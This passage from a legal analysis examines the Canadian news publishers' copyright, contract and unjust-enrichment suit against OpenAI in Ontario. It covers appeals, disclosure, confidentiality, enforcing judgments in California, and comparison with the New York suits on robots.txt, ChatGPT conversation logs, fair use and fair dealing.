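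In 2024, Justice Roy of the Federal Court declared that Parks Canada's use of the password was fair dealing, since the agency had bought the only type of subscription on offer. He also declared that lawfully obtaining and using a password is not circumvention. Geist (2026) considered the decision a major win for users because it was the first court ruling that fair dealing applied to the rules on digital locks.

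The Federal Court of Appeal set aside both declarations on 19 March 2026 (2026 FCA 56). According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, the court held that they had no practical use, because a declaration must settle a live dispute between the parties. The declaration on fair dealing answered an infringement claim that Blacklock's had already abandoned. The one on passwords was generic and self-evident, and Justice Roy had not decided whether a password was a protection measure. MBM's *Blacklock's Reporter v. Attorney General of Canada, 2026 FCA 56* confirms that the government could not keep the declarations merely for their value as precedents in related cases.

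The appeal judges did not decide whether Justice Roy had interpreted the Copyright Act correctly. They also said they were neither endorsing nor criticizing his remark that Blacklock's paywall was not the protection measure. OpenAI can therefore still cite his reasoning to argue that a paywall is not a digital lock and that fair dealing can excuse circumvention. The publishers can reply with a strong argument from the text of the Act, in which Parliament listed exceptions to the rules on digital locks and did not include fair dealing.

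The case would also be of limited use to OpenAI because Parks Canada had paid for its password. If OpenAI got past a paywall without an account, Justice Roy's reasoning about passwords would not apply. If somebody at OpenAI had bought a subscription and used it for scraping, the reasoning would help OpenAI defend against the circumvention claim. But that person would probably have had to agree to the publisher's terms when registering, which would make the contract claim much easier to prove.

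### Unjust enrichment

To win on unjust enrichment, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant gained something, that the plaintiff suffered a corresponding loss, and that no legal reason justifies the gain. The plaintiff does not have to prove a broken promise or any other wrong. The publishers say that OpenAI obtained their articles for free, that they lost the licence fees they could have charged, and that nothing entitled OpenAI to keep the benefit.

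OpenAI clearly gained something by not paying for a licence, but in *Peel v. Canada* (1992) the Supreme Court held that a saved expense counts as an enrichment only if the defendant would inevitably have had to pay it. OpenAI could argue that it would have trained its models without these articles, which were a small part of an enormous dataset. That argument is less convincing for retrieval, because a user who asks about yesterday's council meeting in Hamilton needs current local reporting.

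**Corresponding deprivation.** The publishers still have their articles, so their loss is the licence fee. But they could have charged a fee only if OpenAI needed their permission. If the Copyright Act did not cover the copying and no contract prohibited it, OpenAI would say it did not need permission under Canadian law. The problem is worse for works that a publisher holds under a non-exclusive licence, because the publisher normally cannot license them to anyone else, so any lost fee would belong to the copyright owner.

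The need for a corresponding loss also limits how much the publishers could recover. According to *Babstock*, unjust enrichment returns what passed from the plaintiff to the defendant. They might recover a reasonable licence fee this way, but not a share of the billions of dollars OpenAI earns from its products.

An unjust enrichment claim fails if the defendant has a legal reason to keep the gain. Under *Garland v. Consumers' Gas* (2004), a judge first looks for an established reason, such as a contract, a gift or a statute. If there is none, the defendant can still rely on the parties' reasonable expectations or public policy. Fair dealing would probably count as a legal reason, since the Supreme Court of Canada treats it as a right of users. OpenAI might also rely on American fair use for copying in the United States, and a judge would then have to decide which country's law governs the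 claim. The publishers would respond that, given their terms, no one could reasonably expect free commercial use.

Unjust enrichment is therefore the least promising of their claims. It adds little if they win on copyright or contract, and it is hard to establish if they lose on both.

### Whether the Copyright Act displaces the other claims

Justice Kimmel deferred OpenAI's argument that the Copyright Act pre-empts the claims for breach of contract and unjust enrichment. The argument starts from the principle that copyright exists only on the terms Parliament has set. Sookman (2026), in *ALAI Copyright*, quotes a recent restatement of this principle in *Fazio v. Altus*, which relies on the Supreme Court's decision in *Compo v. Blue Crest* (1979). The Act itself provides that nobody is entitled to copyright except under an Act of Parliament. OpenAI can argue that if fair dealing allows a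 company to copy an article, a publisher should not be able to cancel that right through terms linked at the bottom of a web page.

A 2012 Supreme Court decision gives this argument some support. Canada's broadcasting regulator had proposed letting television stations charge cable companies for carrying their signals. The majority held that the regulator could not allow this, partly because the charges would have created something equivalent to a new copyright and upset the balance Parliament had struck between owners and users.

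The publishers reply that a contract does not create copyright, because it binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Businesses regularly make contracts about information that copyright does not protect. Canada's Copyright Act has no general pre-emption section like the one in the American Act. In *Century 21*, the court upheld a contract claim and copyright claims arising from the same scraping.

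This reply is persuasive when a company has knowingly accepted the terms. It is less persuasive for browsewrap terms that bind every visitor, since these come close to a private copyright written by the publisher. It hardly helps the publishers with unjust enrichment, where they have no promise to point to.

OpenAI also has trouble reconciling its argument that the Copyright Act displaces the contract claim with its position that the Act does not reach copying abroad. If the Act does not apply to copying in Iowa, it is hard to see why it should override a promise about that copying. OpenAI could say that Parliament deliberately left foreign copying to foreign law, but a decision not to regulate something is a weak basis for cancelling contracts about it.

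## The next steps in the OpenAI case

OpenAI can take its objection to the Supreme Court of Canada only with leave to appeal. Under the Supreme Court Act, it has 60 days from the Court of Appeal's judgment to apply, so the deadline is 12 January 2027 unless a judge extends it. No application was publicly known by early December 2026. If OpenAI files one, it will appear on the Supreme Court's online docket.

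### Leave to appeal

Three Supreme Court judges normally decide a leave application on written arguments and give no reasons. They ask whether the case raises an issue of public importance, or a legal issue important enough for the Supreme Court to settle. A mistake by the Court of Appeal is not enough to get leave. In recent years the Supreme Court has granted fewer than one application in ten.

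OpenAI's most promising issue is whether selling online to people in a province counts as doing business there, a question Justice LeBel left open in *Van Breda*. The answer would affect every foreign company that sells software to Canadians. The publishers can reply that the Supreme Court revisited the *Van Breda* test as recently as 2025, in *Sinclair*, and that it should wait for a case with fuller evidence.

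The Court would have little reason to hear the online sales issue if Justice Miller upheld the order on another ground, such as the publishers' website terms, because its ruling might not change the result.

The Court usually needs a few months to decide on leave. A full appeal would probably add more than a year.

An application does not automatically pause the lawsuit. OpenAI would have to ask for a stay and show that its appeal raises a serious issue, that it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and that waiting would hurt the publishers less than going ahead would hurt OpenAI. Legal fees rarely count as irreparable harm, but having to reveal trade secrets might. A confidentiality order reduces that risk. The two sides could also agree to wait.

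### Filing a defence without giving up the objection

OpenAI raised its objection to jurisdiction first because a defendant that argues the merits generally accepts the court's authority, which lawyers call attornment.

If OpenAI filed a defence while its leave application was pending, the publishers could argue that it had abandoned its objection. OpenAI can protect itself by getting the publishers' written agreement, or a judge's order, that the defence does not affect the objection. Filing no defence would be much riskier, because the publishers could then ask for default judgment and the court would treat OpenAI as having admitted the facts in their claim.

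In its defence, OpenAI will probably raise the arguments on territorial scope and pre-emption that Justice Kimmel left for later, claim fair dealing, and deny that it ever agreed to the publishers' terms. In Ontario, a defendant that intends to prove a different version of the facts must set out that version in its defence, not just deny the plaintiff's. OpenAI may therefore have to say publicly, at least in general terms, where it copied the articles and trained its models.

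### A motion to strike on territorial scope

OpenAI could ask a judge to strike the copyright claim before trial, as Meta successfully did in *Clare*. OpenAI would have to argue the merits on such a motion, so bringing one too early would raise the same attornment problem.

It could also seek summary judgment, in which a judge decides all or part of a case on written evidence because no issue requires a trial. These two procedures and the jurisdiction motion each treat facts differently.

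| | Jurisdiction motion | Motion to strike | Summary judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an Ontario court hear the case? | Could the pleaded facts support a valid claim? | Does any issue require a trial? |
| Evidence | Affidavits and cross-examination | Normally none | Affidavits and cross-examination |
| Standard | Publishers need a good arguable case | OpenAI must show that the claim plainly cannot succeed | OpenAI must show that there is no genuine issue for trial |
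| If OpenAI wins | Publishers can sue elsewhere | The claim ends, unless they can amend it | The claim ends |

Both sides filed evidence on the jurisdiction motion. *Jackson v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), a later Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruling on the confidentiality of that evidence, lists affidavits from OpenAI's side and an expert report from the publishers. Lawyers cross-examined three of OpenAI's witnesses in June 2025.

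On a motion to strike, OpenAI could not use those affidavits to prove that it trained its models in the United States. The judge would have to accept the publishers' allegations as true, including that copies of OpenAI's models run in a Toronto data centre, so the whole copyright claim would be hard to strike. A more realistic aim would be to strike only the part about training, which could remove most of the potential damages.

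The publishers would argue that the law on foreign training is unsettled and that a judge should decide it after hearing all the evidence. Courts often accept that argument when a claim is novel, but the Supreme Court said in *Babstock* that a judge should still strike such a claim if it would fail on the facts alleged. If the pleadings put every training copy in Iowa, the judge would learn nothing more at trial about what the Copyright Act means.

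If OpenAI won a motion to strike, the publishers might be able to rewrite their claim, since Ontario judges generally have to allow amendments that do not cause unfair prejudice. If OpenAI lost, it would need permission to appeal to the Divisional Court, a branch of the Superior Court that hears some appeals. A failed motion should therefore cause less delay than the jurisdiction appeal did.

Summary judgment would let OpenAI prove where its computers were, but the publishers would ask to see the records behind its evidence and question the people who swore to it. OpenAI might prefer a third option, in which the two sides agree on the basic facts about training and ask a judge to decide only the legal question.

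### What the publishers need from OpenAI's records

According to *Summary of Proposed Changes to the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario*, each side in an Ontario case has to list and produce all relevant documents within its power, possession or control. Lawyers then question a representative of each opposing company under oath before trial. Each party is limited to seven hours of questioning unless the other side or a judge allows more, which seems likely in a case this large.

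The publishers know what was on their own websites. They know much less about what happened after a crawler left.

| What they need to learn | Records that could show it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any article passed through a computer in Canada | Crawler logs, cloud-computing bills | A copy made in Canada can infringe even under the fixation rule |
| Where OpenAI kept its datasets and backups | Dataset inventories, storage settings | The same |
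| Where its finished models run | Deployment records, contracts with Microsoft | Weights in Toronto may contain copies of articles |
| What ChatGPT told people in Canada | Conversation logs | Answers that repeat articles avoid most of the territorial problem |
| Which OpenAI company controlled each step | Agreements within the group | A judgment binds only the companies found liable |

Old records may be the hardest to find. The publishers allege that OpenAI has scraped their content since 2015, and a technology company has little reason to keep a crawler's network logs for a decade unless it expects a lawsuit. Backups of the datasets are more likely to survive, but they may show what OpenAI copied without showing where it first saved the copies.

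Companies outside the lawsuit hold some of the evidence. An Ontario judge can order Microsoft Canada to produce relevant documents in some circumstances, but has no direct way to compel its parent company in Washington state to do so. The publishers could apply to the federal court there under an American statute that lets federal courts order people in their districts to give evidence for foreign cases. They could use the same statute to seek records from Common Crawl, whose archive they suspect OpenAI of using.

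OpenAI can in turn ask the publishers where each site was hosted, what licences they have sold and how they came to own their articles. Establishing ownership could take a lot of work, because a publisher may own the copyright in a staff reporter's story but not in the freelance piece beside it. In *Robertson v. Thomson* (2006), a freelance writer's suit against the publisher of The Globe and Mail, the Supreme Court held that the newspaper could not put freelancers' articles in certain electronic databases without their consent. Nobody can examine 10.65 million works individually, so the two sides will probably need a sample and argue over how to choose it.

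### Keeping technical evidence confidential

OpenAI has already obtained two orders. A protective order of 6 May 2025 controls who may see its confidential material, and a sealing order that Justice Kimmel granted on 14 August 2025 keeps some of that material out of the public court file.

Documents that parties exchange before trial do not normally go into the court file, so the protective order matters more during disclosure. According to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, the order lets the publishers' outside lawyers, certain company representatives and independent experts review the material under restrictions. Ontario also generally bars parties from using an opponent's disclosed documents outside the case, so the publishers could not simply pass OpenAI's crawler records to an American newspaper with its own lawsuit.

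Sealing matters when a party files the evidence for a motion or a trial. According to Canadian Lawyer, the person seeking secrecy must show that openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest, that no reasonable alternative would prevent the harm, and that the benefits of sealing outweigh its negative effects. Justice Kimmel accepted fair competition as an important public interest.

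For most of the listed documents, the order covered only particular paragraphs and sentences, including three paragraphs of an affidavit by Shantanu Jain, one of OpenAI's witnesses.

Even so, OpenAI nearly lost control of some of the information. The publishers' expert, Michael Candore, repeated part of Jain's confidential evidence in his report, and nobody blacked out the passage in the public version. In September 2025, that version reached lawyers for Michael Dean Jackson, who is suing the same OpenAI companies in a proposed class action in British Columbia. They offered the report to a judge there on 5 December, the day Justice Kimmel signed the sealing order she had granted in August.

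OpenAI had the order amended to cover the passage, and Jackson asked Justice Kimmel to rule that he could still use his copy. She refused in April 2026. She held that her original order had always covered later references to the sealed evidence, and that the passage's confidentiality could still be restored because Jackson's lawyers had not yet filed or relied on it. But she rejected OpenAI's accusation that the lawyers had tried to exploit a mistake, and she did not make Jackson pay OpenAI's legal costs.

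Keeping the location of OpenAI's training systems secret will be harder to justify at trial. The location was background on a motion about which court should hear the case, but it could determine the outcome of the copyright claim. A judge who dismissed that claim because the copying happened abroad would have to explain the decision to the public while revealing no more than necessary about where the computers were.

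### Which procedural rules apply

The case is proceeding under Ontario's existing Rules of Civil Procedure, a 1990 regulation that the province is still amending. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026), in force since 1 September, requires lawyers to certify that quotations from legal authorities in their written arguments are accurate.

Larger reforms could affect the publishers more. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a working group's final report from December 2025, which proposed that parties produce the documents they rely on and those they know the other side would need. The report also proposed limiting pre-trial questioning to about three hours in most cases. Both changes would probably favour OpenAI, because the publishers need information that only OpenAI has and would have to trust OpenAI to identify documents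 that hurt its own case.

None of this had replaced the old system by late 2026. *Statement* (Downey and Morawetz, 2026), by Ontario's attorney general and the former chief justice of the Superior Court, promised reform in stages. The changes listed for 2026 included simpler ways to resolve disputes when a witness refuses to answer a question before trial. Downey and Morawetz were still exploring a system in which parties present their evidence near the start of a case. In November, *Reforming the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario* (Semple, 2026) asked whether the project, which began with calls for a complete rewrite, would achieve little in the end.

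Wilbur reports that, under a separate proposal on AI-generated evidence, a judge could ask the party presenting such evidence for the prompts, the name of the AI system and details of its training data. This would apply to the publishers if they filed ChatGPT's answers to show that it had memorized their articles. They could supply the prompts, but only OpenAI could describe the training data.

There is no good basis for predicting a trial date. *Key Proposed Changes to the Rules* (Jamal, 2025) explains that the working group's earlier proposals were meant to bring cases to judgment within two years. The OpenAI case passed the two-year mark in November 2026, before the two sides had reached ordinary disclosure.

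### Collecting a money judgment in California

If the publishers win damages, an appeal by OpenAI would normally suspend payment until the Court of Appeal ruled. After that, the publishers could try to collect in Ontario, for instance by seizing money that businesses there owe OpenAI for its services. To collect a large award, they would probably have to go to court in California.

Statutory damages for commercial infringement start at $500 per work, so the minimum for 10.65 million works is about $5.3 billion. A judge can award less than that if the works are in a single medium and even the minimum would be grossly disproportionate. OpenAI could argue that a training dataset is a single medium.

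Canada and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, so state law governs. California has a statute that covers foreign money judgments if they are final and enforceable in the country where they were issued. The publishers would have to bring a new lawsuit there, usually within ten years, but the California judge would not retry the copyright case. Once recognized, the judgment would have the same force as a California judgment, and the publishers could use it to seize bank accounts and other assets.

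OpenAI could resist on several grounds, including personal jurisdiction, which a California court examines under its own standards as well as Ontario's. A company can lose this objection by appearing voluntarily in the foreign case, unless it appeared only to contest jurisdiction or protect property. OpenAI's decision to defend on the merits in Ontario could therefore help the publishers years later, though OpenAI would say it had no real choice after losing its motion.

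A recent American decision should also help them. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a Californian to sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California over tracking software it placed on his phone during an online purchase. If a Canadian company can be sued in California over its online dealings with people there, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it is unfair for a Californian company to be sued in Canada on the same basis.

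The other main objection is public policy. Alan Wofsy, a San Francisco art publisher, reproduced photographs from a catalogue of Picasso's work, and a French court eventually ordered him to pay €2 million. A federal judge in California refused to recognize the judgment, reasoning that American law would have protected Wofsy under fair use, a defence that France does not have. In 2022 the appeals court reversed the ruling because it seriously doubted that his copying was fair use.

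OpenAI could distinguish the case if American courts had held by then that training on news articles is fair use. It would still have to show that enforcing the Canadian judgment would offend a fundamental American policy, and a difference between the two countries' laws would not be enough. If the Ontario judgment rested on a breach of website terms, fair use would be a much weaker objection.

California's statute also excludes fines and penalties. That may give OpenAI an argument against punitive damages, and perhaps against a very large statutory award. But in an earlier ruling in the Wofsy case, the appeals court held that the €2 million was not a penalty under the statute, partly because it went to the copyright holder and not to the French state.

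### Why an injunction is harder to enforce

The California statute covers only judgments for money. To enforce an order to stop copying, the publishers would have to ask an American judge to recognize it out of respect for the Canadian court, a principle called comity. The judge would have more freedom to refuse, particularly if the order restricted what OpenAI could do for Americans.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the worldwide injunction against Google in *Equustek* in June 2017. The following month, Google asked a federal court in San Jose, California, to declare the injunction unenforceable in the United States. Equustek did not defend the case.

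Judge Edward Davila granted a preliminary injunction that November and made it permanent in December. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. He held that the Canadian order conflicted with this protection because the websites in Google's search results belonged to other people. He did not decide whether the order also violated the right to free speech.

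Google then asked the British Columbia court to limit the original order, and in 2018 Justice Smith refused. Under the American ruling, American law did not require Google to remove the search results, but Google could still remove them without breaking that law, so the order stayed in force in Canada.

Section 230 would be a poor defence to an order against scraping, because the publishers are suing OpenAI for its own copying. It might be slightly more relevant to answers that quote a retrieved web page, although OpenAI's model helps write those answers. OpenAI would more likely rely on fair use and free speech, especially if an Ontario judge ordered it to stop using a model worldwide.

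The publishers could reduce that risk by asking for a narrower order, such as one forbidding OpenAI to crawl their websites or to offer Canadians a service that retrieves the publishers' articles. If OpenAI disobeyed, an Ontario judge could find it in contempt and fine it. OpenAI would be reluctant to ignore the fines while it had Canadian customers.

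## How the case compares with news publishers' suits in the United States

American news publishers are suing OpenAI over about as many works as Canadian publishers are, and their cases are much further along. As an American company, OpenAI could hardly dispute that American courts have jurisdiction over it, so the parties did not spend two years on that question, as those in Ontario did. By September 2026, both sides had gathered enough evidence to ask a New York judge to rule on fair use without a trial.

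### The suits before Judge Stein

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and four other news organizations followed.

| Plaintiff | Best-known titles | Sued |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | The New York Times | December 2023 |
| The Intercept | The Intercept | February 2024 |
| Daily News group | New York Daily News, Chicago Tribune | April 2024 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Mother Jones, Reveal | June 2024 |
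| Ziff Davis | CNET, IGN, Mashable, PCMag | April 2025 |

In *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*, Downes (2026) comments on a September post about two later suits, but these five plaintiffs and the companies they are suing filed the motions now before the court.

In April 2025, a judicial panel combined a dozen cases by authors and news publishers and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Under this procedure, called multidistrict litigation, one judge handles everything before trial. The suits remain separate, so Judge Stein can dismiss a claim by Ziff Davis and leave a similar one by The Times in place.

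In the US suits, the only choice of forum was between American districts. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) justifies suing in New York partly because OpenAI sold ChatGPT subscriptions to people there. Justice Kimmel relied on the same kind of sales in Ontario, where the question was whether a Canadian court could hear the case at all.

Ziff Davis sued the same ten OpenAI companies as the Canadian publishers did. The four that left the Ontario case are therefore still defending themselves in New York.

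### What the judge has dismissed

Judge Stein's first major opinion, on 4 April 2025, let the main copyright claims proceed. American copyright owners have three years to sue, and IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he refused OpenAI's request to dismiss claims about older copying. OpenAI had argued that a publisher as sophisticated as The Times should have acted sooner. According to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), the judge found that few articles about OpenAI's products existed at the time and that nothing would have prompted a news organization to look for them.

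Canada's Copyright Act also has a three-year limit for suing, which runs from when the owner knew or should have known of the infringement. The Canadian publishers allege scraping since 2015, so they could use Judge Stein's reasoning. That reasoning is slightly awkward for them, though, because they argue that OpenAI is sophisticated and so must have known about their website terms.

The April opinion also narrowed the suits. American law forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice, to hide an infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed all the removal claims against Microsoft and The Times's removal claim against OpenAI. The Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting could continue theirs against OpenAI.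 Canada has a similar rule, but the Canadian publishers' four claims did not include it.

In 2026 the US Supreme Court limited liability for contributing to other people's infringement in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider. The news publishers then dropped their argument that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. In August Judge Stein dismissed those claims and refused to let The Times and the Daily News group add similar ones against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Some trademark claims are also out of the case. The dispute now centres on what OpenAI itself copied, as it does in Ontario.

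### The *Ziff Davis* ruling on robots.txt

Ziff Davis earns most of its money from advertising, licensing and commissions, and usually does not put its articles behind paywalls. It therefore argued that its robots.txt files were digital locks and that OpenAI's crawler had ignored them. Judge Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, describes the decision as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

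Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) gives two reasons. First, a robots.txt file does not control access any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. Second, a crawler that disregards the file has not circumvented anything, because circumvention requires an act like decryption or breaking in that disables a lock.

The second reason would be easier to apply in Canada, because the two countries define circumvention in almost the same words. But the U.S. definition of an access control requires a visitor to apply information, a process or a treatment to get in. The Canadian definition has no such requirement, so the publishers' argument that robots.txt qualifies is slightly stronger in Canada, though still weak.

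Judge Stein distinguished an older case in which a robots.txt file had prevented people from viewing archived pages. A Canadian publisher whose server blocks GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, would therefore have a better claim than one that only names GPTBot in a robots.txt file.

He also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment. Section 301 of the American Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright. Ziff Davis said its claim was different because it concerned the use of articles to develop technology, not just their reproduction. The judge found that the claim was still, in substance, about unauthorized use of copyrighted works. Canada has no equivalent provision, so the ruling is weak authority against the Ontario claim.

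The Canadian publishers have a claim for breach of website terms, which their American counterparts largely lack. None of Ziff Davis's nine claims was of this kind. A New York publisher would have difficulty bringing one, because the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Stein, held in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) that copyright law overrode a lyrics website's contract claim about copying.

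Ziff Davis kept its claims about training and about copies in ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI had not asked the judge to dismiss. It also kept a claim that OpenAI distributed articles without their copyright information. It supported that claim partly with a sample of WebText, an early training dataset. OpenAI had published the sample on GitHub, and Ziff Davis says it found hundreds of its articles there in full. The Canadian publishers can search the same sample for their own articles without waiting for OpenAI to disclose anything.

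### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to real users. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that The Times' first demand, in May 2025, was for 1.4 billion conversations. For several months that year, OpenAI had to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

The two sides then fought over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objects that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's answers, and says the publishers conceded this. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises disclosure, ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample in November 2025, with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

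In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more records, which predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), OpenAI also had to produce parts of its president's journal.

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its main brief in the news cases, reports what experts for both sides found.

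| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| OpenAI's expert asked about random articles | 710 articles, over 68,000 answers | No verbatim passages |
| OpenAI's expert tried to force the model to repeat articles | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis tried the same | Over 250 million prompts | Passages from under 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each |

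Twenty-four passages in 20 million conversations is a rate of 0.00012%. Any one user is very unlikely to see such a passage, but at the same rate a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. The figure also excludes close paraphrases.

The publishers dispute whether OpenAI should be able to use the sample, and in July The New York Times asked the court to forbid it in its *Motion for Sanctions* (2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools for finding their work in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI still relied on the sample in September.

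The last row of the table matters most for Ontario. If the models had memorized passages from 2.6% of the Canadian publishers' 10.65 million works, that would be at most about 277,000 works, and 4.4% of an article may not be a substantial part of it. But the result suggests that a systematic search could find far more examples than a lawyer might collect by hand. The American experts used models that OpenAI had not released to the public, so the Canadian publishers would need a court order or OpenAI's agreement to repeat the test.

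The conversation logs may be less useful in Ontario than they seem, because the publishers there mainly need answers that ChatGPT gave to people in Canada, and a sample without identifying details might not show where each user was. An Ontario judge could order a separate Canadian sample, but would then face the same privacy objections that took the New York court months to resolve.

### Summary judgment and the government's intervention

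OpenAI, Microsoft and the five news organizations all asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) notes that the public versions of their filings black out many traffic figures and revenue comparisons.

OpenAI makes three arguments in its brief: that training is fair use, that its web-browsing tool is lawful, and that the claims about copyright information fail. None of them concerns where the copying took place, which is the basis of OpenAI's main defence in Canada.

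OpenAI relies on implied licence as well as fair use to defend the browsing tool. It cites *Field v. Google* (2006), in which a court held that a website owner had given Google an implied licence to store his pages because he knew how to opt out and chose not to. OpenAI could try the same argument in Ontario, but the argument would be weak for any period when a publisher's robots.txt file disallowed OpenAI's crawler.

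The Times argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its journalism to build commercial substitutes for it, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

On 1 September, three days before these motions, the US Department of Justice filed a statement supporting OpenAI. The government is not a party, but a federal statute lets it send lawyers to protect its interests in other people's lawsuits. Its lawyers called training highly transformative. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports their warning that if developers had to pay for licences, only the largest technology companies could afford to train models, and American developers would fall behind foreign competitors that do not respect American copyright. The lawyers took no position on whether licensing was practical.

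Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, calls the Justice Department's statement a huge victory for OpenAI, though the judge is free to ignore it. Sag, a law professor, has long defended this view of fair use and agrees with most of the statement. The department's position conflicts with the Copyright Office's, and Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the statement surprised key agencies. The news publishers replied on 28 September that it deserved no weight because it ignored the evidence in the case, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026).

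An Ontario judge would have even less reason to defer to it. The argument about American competitiveness is irrelevant to Canada's Copyright Act, although OpenAI could make a similar argument about Canadian developers.

On 6 November, Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that supports neither side. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the foundation considers training likely to be fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. If Judge Stein agreed, that would be somewhat encouraging for the Canadian publishers. OpenAI's fair use defence would be weakest for retrieval, and its territorial argument is also weakest there, because retrieval for a user in Canada is the copying with the strongest Canadian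 connection under *SOCAN*.

He had not ruled by early December 2026. In the related authors' case, both sides finished their written arguments in late November and were waiting for a hearing date, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Axios expects a decision within months on whether all or part of the news case should go to trial in 2027.

| | Ontario | New York |
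|---|---|---|
| Number of works | 10.65 million for copyright | 10.8 million |
| Forum | Contested up to the Court of Appeal | Power of American courts not in dispute |
| Place of copying | Could defeat most of the copyright claim | Not among OpenAI's arguments for summary judgment |
| Website terms | Claimed by all the publishers | Not among Ziff Davis's claims, and hard to bring |
| Unjust enrichment | Undecided | Dismissed in *Ziff Davis* |
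| robots.txt as a digital lock | Undecided | Dismissed in *Ziff Davis* |
| Copyright information removed from articles | Not claimed | Some claims still alive |
| Disclosure | Evidence on jurisdiction only | Over 100 million logs ordered, plus internal records and expert studies |
| Stage | Before a defence on the merits | Awaiting summary judgment |

### Fair use in the American cases

American judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. They can also consider other factors, and no purpose automatically rules out fair use.

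On the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, OpenAI says the articles were written for people to read, whereas it copied them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. The second factor, the nature of the copied work, helps OpenAI because news is factual. The third, the amount copied, is harder for OpenAI because training involves copying whole articles, but it can say that the public never sees those copies.

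Much of the evidence concerns the fourth factor. Avi Goldfarb, an economist working for OpenAI, compared people's browsing before and after they started using ChatGPT and found no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI adds that The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. The publishers' experts criticized Goldfarb's analysis but, by OpenAI's account, offered no measurement of their own. Goldfarb's findings may not hold for all the Ontario plaintiffs, because a small Canadian daily could be in a very different position from The Times.

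OpenAI relies on two California rulings from June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, because the plaintiffs had not produced good evidence of market harm. He suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win by showing that AI-written works were flooding the market, a theory lawyers call market dilution. The Justice Department called the theory deeply flawed, and Sag points out that Chhabria had not needed it to decide the case.

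The Times says those rulings do not apply to its case because the authors had not shown that the models' output competed with their books. The rulings also came from trial courts in another part of the country, so Judge Stein does not have to follow them.

One appeal decision has helped the publishers. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, an appeals court based in Philadelphia, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a defunct legal research company. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool, and the court held that this was not fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI. The Times can still argue that OpenAI copied its work to build a rival product, as ROSS did with Westlaw's. OpenAI has a good answer, because ROSS's tool did little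 except compete with Westlaw, whereas people use ChatGPT for many purposes unrelated to news.

### Fair dealing in Canada

OpenAI would have to adapt its fair use argument in Toronto, because it would first need to show that its copying was for one of the purposes listed in Canada's Copyright Act: research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review or news reporting. If the purpose qualifies, the judge then decides whether the dealing was fair.

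Research is the obvious fair dealing purpose for OpenAI to claim. In *CCH* (2004 SCC 13), which concerned a law library's copying service, the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should interpret research broadly and that lawyers working for profit can be doing research. In *SOCAN v. Bell* (2012), it held that people listening to 30-second previews in an online music store were researching what to buy.

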